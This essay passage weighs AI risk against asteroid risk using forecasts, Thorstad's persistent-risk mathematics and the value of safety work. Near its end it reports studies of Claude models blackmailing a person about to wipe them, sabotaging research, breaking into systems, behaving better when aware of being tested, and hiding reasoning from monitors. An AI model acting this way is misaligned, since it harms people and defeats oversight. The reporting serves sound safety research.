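A large asteroid either hits Earth and does enormous damage or misses and does none. AI has many possible outcomes between extinction and no harm, and some forecasts estimate their chances separately. Hadshar summarises the AI results of a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and how likely it was to cause extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The institute's 2026 panel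 answered a similar question about catastrophe, once assuming slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

Median forecasts of harm caused by AI:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
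| Extinction, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Catastrophe, experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The catastrophe forecasts include extinction. Subtracting the chance of extinction gives a rough estimate, because the forecasts are medians, of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that leaves more than 5,000 survivors. For the superforecasters, this is about 1.75%, more than four times the chance they gave to extinction. For the experts, it is 9%, three times the chance they gave to extinction.

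Extinction still accounts for more of the expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, while a 1.75% chance of losing a tenth of humanity means 14 million. On the experts' figures, the tolls are 240 million and 72 million. Excluding extinction therefore leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the total, or more if the lesser catastrophes would kill well over a tenth of humanity. Even 14 million expected deaths is far more than the expected toll from asteroids over the rest of the century, at about 91 deaths a year.

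Someone who doubts that AI will cause an existential catastrophe may still expect lesser ones, and how likely they should consider those depends on their reasons for doubt. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that millions of people live in remote places and that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This is an argument against extinction, but not against a catastrophe that kills a billion people in cities. Others argued that sufficiently advanced AI would not arrive in time, or that AI systems would have no ill intent. If those arguments work, they also lower the chance of some lesser catastrophes, though people could still use AI to make biological weapons. Some catastrophes with more than 5,000 survivors would also be existential, because the survivors might never rebuild. Someone who rules out every existential catastrophe has to exclude those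 from the remaining risk too.

The sceptics in the 2023 study were more worried about harm in general than about existential catastrophe. Their median estimate for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, against 20% for the concerned group. When the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 30% and 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be. The sceptics' 30% covers extinction as well as survivable harm, and few people would base a budget on a thousand-year forecast, but it shows that people can doubt that AI will cause extinction this century and still be seriously worried about it.

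The exact numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the questions used odds instead of percentages. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee said the effect was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters. Another commenter replied that it could be a thousand times smaller and still matter.

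We also don't know whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Some of the tournament's low estimates of risk rested on doubts about how fast AI would improve, so they now look too low. The 2026 forecasts for rapid progress therefore deserve more attention than those for slow progress.

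These death tolls leave out some harms. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 were $70 billion with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. Democracies becoming authoritarian could damage the long-term future, while cybercrime losses are an ordinary cost, though they recur every year.

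### Sudden takeover and gradual collapse

An asteroid does its worst damage in a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of route to existential catastrophe "decisive". Her example is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and seizes computers, factories and power supplies to make more of them. She argues that AI could also lead to catastrophe by an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

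She illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or the news begin to riot. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

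In the paperclip story, one system starts the trouble, its influence spreads quickly through all of society, and nothing limits its growth. In the story of 2040, many AI systems cause separate problems, each affecting only parts of society at first. The damage spreads throughout society because the problems make one another worse.

A hypothetical example shows how much this interaction could matter. Suppose a society suffers ten serious shocks, each with a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse. The total risk is about 1%. If each shock weakens the society so that the next is 1.5 times as likely to cause collapse, the total rises to about 11%, although no single shock has more than a 4% chance of causing it.

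If Kasirzadeh is right, AI could pose an existential risk even if superintelligence is impossible. Her argument resembles Ord's point about risk factors, except that in hers the lesser harms combine to cause the catastrophe themselves. Inaction would also be more dangerous than it looks, because each disruption could seem bearable when it happened.

But she does not show that the final collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why people would fail to rebuild afterwards, and the world did recover from the disruption of COVID-19. Connections between countries also make it easier to send food and equipment where they are needed.

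Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes computer simulations and monitoring for signs that society is close to a breaking point. Her scenario makes the accumulative route conceivable, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that route is until someone builds a convincing model.

A doubter can therefore reasonably think that society would recover from Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario. It would still be a disaster, with wars and continent-wide blackouts, so the scenario supports the second premise even if it fails as an account of existential risk. The decisive and accumulative routes also call for different work. For the decisive route, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she recommends a network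 of bodies that would have plenty to do even if superintelligence never arrived. Each would watch one sector and share what it finds, as financial regulators do.

### Whether AI would replace humanity

Barnett accepts Bostrom's astronomical waste argument for an asteroid impact that leaves Earth lifeless or barely habitable, since complex life might never evolve again. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably still exist, and could build their own civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be an absolute disaster for the 8 billion people now alive, but intelligent life from Earth would still have its vast future.

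This would weaken the longtermist case for work on AI even if AI were certain to kill everyone. In the comments on Barnett's post, Denkenberger replied that the argument works only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as valuable as one run by humans, because with so much at stake, even a tiny difference in value would outweigh 8 billion lives. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now would probably only delay the end of human control, so the benefit would be some extra time rather than billions of years. Denkenberger pointed out that this requires near certainty that humans will eventually lose control, since the stakes are still astronomical if humanity has even a 1% chance of keeping it for good.

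Denkenberger seems right about the arithmetic, as long as we can say which future would be better. Barnett thinks we usually cannot predict effects so far ahead, and he thinks computers could be conscious. But another commenter, Richardson, doubts that AI systems would have minds enough like ours to build a civilisation.

Tremlett raised a more practical problem. People might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain themselves. The power stations would then fail and the computers would stop, leaving nothing to replace humanity, as with an extinction caused by an asteroid.

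This dispute makes no difference to someone who already puts existential risk at zero. The other half of Barnett's argument, about the harm done by delay, matters much more to them.

### The cost of delay

Deflecting an asteroid that would have missed wastes the money spent on the mission, but delaying AI would also postpone the good it could do. Barnett argues that any AI capable of killing everyone could also bring enormous benefits, such as a cure for ageing. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in that decade.

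Counting only people now alive, reducing extinction risk by ten percentage points would save 800 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so a one-year delay could not lead to nearly that many deaths. A reduction of one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, while about 600 million people die in ten years. Barnett's figure of nearly a billion therefore looks too high, even if AI could prevent every death. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. A ten-year delay that reduced the risk by one point would still lose more lives than it saved if AI would have prevented more than about 13% of the deaths in that time.

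AI might not be able to save so many people so quickly. Guthmann, another commenter, noted that new drugs take at least seven years to get approved, and that many people die from smoking, drinking or obesity even though they know the dangers. He also thought it inconsistent to call the long-term harms unpredictable while taking the benefits for granted.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives estimates of AI's benefits. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. These gains are large but fall far short of ending death from disease and ageing.

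The benefits of rapid AI progress may outweigh the added risk. The institute forecasts that rapid progress would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, this eight-point increase would add 0.8 percentage points to each person's risk of death. For someone with 40 years left to live, the average loss would be about four months. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone, the average loss would be a little over three years, compared with a gain of ten years of life expectancy from rapid progress.

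This comparison overstates the case for rapid progress. Most people alive today will not live to see the full gain in 2100, and many forecasters expected it to be uneven across income groups. The comparison also leaves out dictatorship and the grief of survivors, and a delay would only postpone the benefits of AI. Still, it suggests that someone who cares only about people's lifespans and thinks AI cannot end humanity has good reason to oppose a long general slowdown. If they are right about AI, the slowdown would be worse than a wasted asteroid mission, because people would die waiting for treatments.

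The objection applies only to work that slows AI down. Better monitoring of AI agents or stronger protection for power grids need not delay new medicines. Raveh, also replying to Barnett, suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the general-purpose models that cause most of the worry. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents would do far more for human health, and that their usefulness is what makes them risky. If he is right, some safety measures will delay improvements in health. But Barnett also argues that society learns to handle a technology by living with it, and the commenter titotal pointed out that very rapid change leaves less time to learn, which is a reason for restraint.

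### What happens if nobody acts

AI is more like asteroids in general than like a single asteroid that will miss Earth. However, people can make the danger from AI larger or smaller, and doing nothing about AI also has benefits.

| Danger | Result of inaction if the threat is existential | Result of inaction if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| One large asteroid | It hits, and humanity dies out or never recovers | It misses and does no harm |
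| Asteroids as a class | One large enough to end humanity eventually hits | Smaller ones keep hitting, and occasionally one destroys a city or devastates a region |
| AI | Humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, through a sudden takeover or a gradual collapse | Cyberattacks, AI-assisted weapons and abuses of power remain possible every year, unless ordinary commercial and legal pressure reduces them, while the benefits of AI arrive without delay |

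## Whether lasting danger makes risk reduction worth less

According to the third premise, persistence is a reason to act, since a danger that will not pass by itself needs someone to reduce it. But persistent existential risk also weakens the reason to act, because humanity gains less by surviving this century if something else is likely to end it in the next. Thorstad (2022) makes this argument mathematically in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extending a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He concludes that people who think existential risk is very high may have less reason to prioritize reducing it than they suppose.

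### A future with constant risk

Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *t* centuries is then (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*. With a risk of 0.1%, it comes to 999*v*.

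Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but have no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of the century itself plus everything expected after it. The gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Reducing risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.5*v*. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.5*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only *v*.

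Halving the risk in every century, so that *r* falls from 20% to 10%, raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 9*v*. That gain is ten times as large as the gain from halving this century's risk alone. But Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could lower risk millions of years from now.

A gain of 0.5*v* is still enormous by ordinary standards. If about 10 billion people live in each century, it is equivalent to 5 billion lives. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else, but he accepts that some of this work may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

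### If the future gets better

The assumption that every century has the same value is hard to defend, since later centuries may have more people, living longer and better lives. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad calculates what happens if the value of a century grows over time. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, where *v* is now the value of the present century.

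| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| In proportion to the number of centuries | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| With the square of that number | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | about 50,000*v* |
| With the cube of that number | 60.5*v* | about 74,000*v* | about 75 million *v* |

Growth with the cube of time might occur if people spread through space in all directions at a constant speed. In every row with growth, the work is worth far less when risk is high, because humanity probably won't survive to reach the best centuries.

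Thorstad's result depends on slow growth in value as well as on lasting risk. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that value might rise very quickly and then level off, perhaps at more than a billion times its present level. If risk is 20% per century, even a thousandfold rise after five centuries would make a 10% cut in this century's risk worth about 33*v* instead of 0.1*v*. A billionfold rise would make it worth about 33 million *v*. Thorstad is surely right that exponential growth can't continue forever, but that doesn't rule out a rapid rise that later stops.

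### Cumulative and background risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> future lives by 1 in 100 million to calculate that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this treats the whole billion-year future as secure once humanity avoids the present danger. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average no more than about 2 in a million per century, whereas Ord estimates it at 1 in 6 for this century.

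People today can affect the risk in one period, but they have little control over the cumulative risk over many periods. Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives falls to about 4 billion if the risk is a constant 20% per century, and to about 100 billion if it is 1%.

However, humanity could have a long future even if it has little chance of lasting the full billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 0.001% every thousand years. The chance of surviving for a billion years is only about 0.0045%, but humanity would last 100 million years on average. Thorstad's correction is large only if risk stays high.

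He also criticises estimates that ignore background risk, meaning the dangers that a project leaves in place. One of his examples is a $250 billion biosecurity programme proposed by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assume it would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in every century. If that risk is 2% per century and humanity otherwise survives for a million years, the programme costs about 12.5 cents per year of life saved. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also reduces risk in this century alone, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

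Background risk also affects the comparison with asteroids. *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025) started a discussion in which Trammell defended donations to asteroid monitoring as a clear case of long-term benefit. David T replied that if AI is as dangerous as many longtermists think, an asteroid survey might protect the future for only about three decades before AI made the survey irrelevant. Someone who doubts the danger from AI should therefore value protection from asteroids more than someone who expects AI to end humanity soon.

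Thorstad adds that the future population might be small even without further disasters. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Extinction today would then end or prevent about four times as many lives as there are people now alive, rather than a million times as many. In the discussion that Mathers started, Greenblatt answered that low fertility is unlikely to last indefinitely, because groups that have more children will tend to grow. Greenblatt also argued that people may want to create vast numbers of digital minds. A projection over thousands of years is weak evidence either way, but it is a good reason not to assume that the future population will be as large as resources allow.

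### The time of perils

The most important assumption is that risk stays constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, by contrast, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through a short period. Thorstad takes the name from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that acquire the power to destroy themselves and either learn to limit it or perish.

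Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, including this one, and let *S* be the value of the safe future that follows. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *S*

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than *v*. The second is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of what follows. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk, the values are:

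| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares a short dangerous period to a weekend when you have a 20% chance of dying each day, but will have a long and happy life if you survive. It makes sense to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the danger lasted a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, so you might do better to enjoy the time you had.

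Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting a time of perils to end soon, and finds none convincing. One is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation will become more patient and united, but Thorstad replies that such changes seem too small to reduce risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people bears 5% of the loss from extinction, so taking everyone's interests into account would increase its reason to prevent extinction by at most twentyfold, while the time of perils hypothesis may require risk to fall by a factor of thousands.

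Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But in Aschenbrenner's model, risk comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth. And the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country has a reason to let others pay.

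The remaining argument is that humanity will be safer once it has settled other planets. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia.

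Some of his readers thought he was demanding too much evidence for a fall in risk. One commenter argued that existential risk must have been low in the past, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. If risk is high now, that is already surprising, and it may be no more surprising for it to fall again than to stay high permanently. Others replied that risk could rise and fall repeatedly, and the commenter agreed that he had overlooked this. The exchange gives some reason not to dismiss the hypothesis at the outset, but it can't show that safety would last for millions of years.

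### Whether a small chance of lasting safety is enough

Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in 2022, and later judged the arguments for it inconclusive. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), Chappell replies that neither verdict is enough to dismiss high stakes, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, unless some opposite possibility cancels them out.

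Whether this works depends on how safe the future might become. Suppose the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 16*v*, so a 1% chance of this future adds only 0.16*v* to the expected value of the cut. If the later risk is 1 in a million per century, the same cut is worth about 16,000*v*, and a 1% chance adds 160*v*. To reduce that to the 0.1*v* of the constant-risk model, someone would have to put the chance of such lasting safety at about 1 in 160,000. Thorstad's objections justify considerable doubt about lasting safety, but hardly a probability that low.

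Uncertainty about the level of risk has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, compares two estimates of the chance of extinction. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change, assumed 0.1% per year, which gives humanity less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the risk was at least ten times lower. At 0.01% per year, the chance of surviving that long is about 37%. Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower estimate of risk.

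The same critique suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the critic could only call the estimate a subjective judgement. No one can calculate a better figure, because we have no record of other civilisations that reached this stage.

One reader of *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* objected in the comments that a large future requires an implausibly rapid fall in risk, but later withdrew the objection. He had realised that the future could have unlimited expected value even if risk fell slowly, in proportion to 1 divided by the number of centuries survived. But this is true only if time is unlimited. Suppose risk starts at 20% and falls this way, to 10% in the sixth century and 1% in the 96th. Over a billion years, humanity would then survive for about 58 centuries on average, and halving this century's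 risk would be worth about 7*v*. That is much more than 0.5*v*, but far from astronomical. A slow fall in risk gives the future an enormous value only if later centuries are also much better than this one.

Chappell's reply is therefore a good one for anyone who accepts expected value reasoning and thinks the probability of lasting safety is not tiny. It will not persuade people who object to basing their decisions on small chances of enormous benefits. The reader who withdrew his objection still had that reservation.

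### What this means for lesser harms from AI

Lasting danger does not lower the value of preventing disasters that humanity survives. If AI-assisted attacks kill people in every century, work that prevents one this century saves its victims even if another follows in the next. This benefit does not depend on how long humanity lasts, so Thorstad's argument does not undermine the third premise for non-existential harm. If the work leads to lasting protection, lasting danger makes it worth more, because later generations benefit too.

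His argument does change the comparison between existential and lesser harms. Consider again the safety programme that saves a million lives in expectation by making a non-existential AI catastrophe less likely. For a doubter who thinks extinction by AI is unlikely rather than impossible, it also lowers that risk from 0.01% to 0.009%. With 10 billion people in each century, the value of the second benefit depends on the total existential risk that humanity faces:

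| Total existential risk per century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Expected lives saved by the cut in AI extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 10<sup>16</sup> | 100 billion |

The lesser catastrophe matters more only if total risk stays above 10% per century. Thorstad calls the result a "dialectical flip", because each side's estimate of risk supports its opponents' conclusion. Someone who doubts that AI will end humanity, and thinks pandemics and nuclear war are also unlikely to, must expect a long future, which makes even a 0.01% risk from AI very important. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to end humanity but expects other dangers to remain severe for many centuries should consider lesser harms more important.

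For someone who thinks AI poses no existential risk, the size of the future affects only the value of other uses of their money. If risks from other sources will soon fall to almost nothing, preventing an existential pandemic is far more valuable to a longtermist than preventing an AI disaster that humanity would survive. The advantage is smaller if those risks will stay high for a long time.

AI could determine which of these futures we get. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because he says it raises too many questions for one paper. But *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats superintelligence as a step risk, and suggests that a benign system with no rivals might remove the other existential risks for good. Suppose the arrival of such AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, and the total risk afterwards is 1 in a million per century. Cutting the 1% by a tenth is then worth about 1,000*v*,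 or 10 trillion lives, far more lives than any lesser harm could take. If other dangers instead keep the risk at 20% per century, the same cut is worth 0.005*v*, or 50 million lives.

People who think AI will never be powerful enough to threaten humanity have little reason to expect it to be powerful enough to end every other danger. They need some other route to lasting safety, and Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, economics and space apply to them in full. But for someone who expects AI to be both extremely powerful and safe, the most important task may be to prevent an existential catastrophe from some other source before that AI arrives, and slowing AI down could make such a catastrophe more likely.

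## What AI safety work achieves if AI is not an existential risk

The argument's fourth premise is that available work reduces the danger. People who fear that AI will end humanity chose much of this work with that fear in mind, so a doubter needs to know how much of it would help against harm that humanity survives. One formula covers both possibilities:

gain = *p* × *a* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *M* − *c*

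Let *p* be the chance that AI is existential, meaning that it would cause an existential catastrophe if nobody did safety work. The loss would then be *L*, and the work prevents a share *a* of it. If AI is not existential, the expected loss is *M*, and the work prevents a share *b* of it. The work costs *c*, in the same unit as the losses.

An asteroid that misses kills nobody, so *M* is zero and the second term is also zero, however well the deflection mission goes. For AI, suppose *M* is 50 million deaths, between the 14 million and 72 million implied by the 2022 forecasts. If we count only people now alive, *L* is 8 billion. Let *a* be 1%.

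Expected deaths prevented, before subtracting the cost:

| Chance that AI is existential | Existential case | Other case, if *b* is 1% | Other case, if *b* is 0.1% | Other case, if *b* is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800,000 | 495,000 | 49,500 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | about 500,000 | about 50,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

If *a* and *b* are both 1%, the two terms are equal when *p* is about 0.6%. Someone who puts the chance lower than that should judge the work mainly by what it does about lesser harms. (This holds only if they leave out future generations.)

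For a doubter who sets *p* to zero, the value of the work depends entirely on the carry-over, *b*. If *b* is also zero, the work saves nobody, even though the danger will kill people.

If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme costs the equivalent of 1,000 lives, so with *p* at zero it breaks even if *b* is only 1 in 50,000. *b* would need to be far higher if the same money could save lives as cheaply as malaria nets do, a comparison discussed under the fifth premise.

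### Whether alignment training carries over

An AI system willing to harm people to complete a task could do so on a small or large scale, so there is some reason to expect alignment training to reduce both kinds of harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, attributes the break-ins by Claude models in 2026 to poor operational security and two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Training that removed this willingness might have prevented the break-ins. But training a model to behave well in one situation may not change what it does in another.

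Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with tests in which a model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and can reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one test, the model learns from emails that a man is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the other two, it has a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

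| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same method with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| A small set of conversations in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same conversations without a final rewriting of the AI's answers | 19% |

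Training on examples of good behaviour did little by itself, even though the situations were almost the same as those in the tests. Examples that included the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The advice conversations are the best evidence that training carries over to different situations, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only has to talk. They worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the tests, and the model trained on them did best overall on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Most of the benefit came from a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

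In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

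Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 more narrowly, on situations like those in the tests, and it almost stopped blackmailing. But in situations very unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than the later models Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 4.6.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten common failures, including deception and flattery of the user, by training a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

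There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Anthropic says that the evaluations in the automated study are only proxies for real misconduct, and that nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, but about 8% when researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested.

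Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues were seven months earlier. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues described the methods that worked best after many attempts. Together they suggest that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but that no one should assume it will without checking.

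People who doubt that AI is an existential risk need less from alignment training than people who believe it is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If methods that work today fail on superintelligent systems, their effect on existential risk (*a*) is close to zero. Their effect on lesser harms (*b*) could still be substantial, because a doubter expects harm to come from systems more like today's.

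Even so, *b* will be much smaller than the improvement in a test. Suppose AI systems acting against their makers' wishes would cause 20% of *M*, and people misusing AI would cause the rest. The documents and stories reduced blackmail by about 70%. If a fifth of that effect carries over outside the tests, and a third of the relevant systems receive the training, *b* is 20% × 70% × 20% × 33%, or just under 1%. All of these figures except the 70% are guesses, but some discount of each kind has to apply.

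The baseline reduces *b* again for funders outside the AI companies. Customers don't want an assistant that might blackmail them, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem, and the automated study suggests that some fixes will be cheap. Nielsen calls alignment work "a form of market-supplied safety". If a company would have made an improvement a year later anyway, an outside funder who pays for it now adds one year of protection.

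### Testing, security and incident reporting

Like an asteroid survey, a test for dangerous abilities saves nobody unless someone acts on the result. If a company learns that its model can help design a pathogen, it can add safeguards or delay the release. These precautions would help against an attack whether it would kill 10,000 people or billions, so the tests should keep much of their value even if AI is not an existential risk. Tests for abilities that matter only in an AI takeover will keep less, but there are probably few such abilities, since a system that can break into a data centre to copy itself can also break into a hospital's computers.

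Tests of AI models have found some ordinary dangers. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers misbehaved, for example by sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Someone who doubts that AI could cause human extinction could easily care about both.

But testing can also do harm. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests with safeguards switched off. A falsely reassuring test may also lead a company to give a model access to systems it would otherwise have kept closed, for example if the company believes the model never misbehaves but the true rate is 8%. In either case, *b* for that test could be negative.

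Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, shows how work with a distant goal can be useful sooner. Lindsey says his team at Anthropic used to focus on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that should help within 18 months, including investigations of why models attacked real systems. The change suggests that the team's skills carried over to lesser harms, but that the original plan was not the best way to reduce them.

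Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Safety staff who rely on reading a model's reasoning may therefore miss more misconduct, from minor fraud to actions that could cause a catastrophe.

Security work, such as preventing the theft of AI models, probably keeps more of its value than alignment training if AI is not an existential risk. A thief who steals a model can undo its safety training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to give far more help with making pandemic agents. Good security therefore protects both the public and the alignment work already done. This protection lasts only until somebody publishes an equally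 capable model, which criminals can download instead of stealing the first one.

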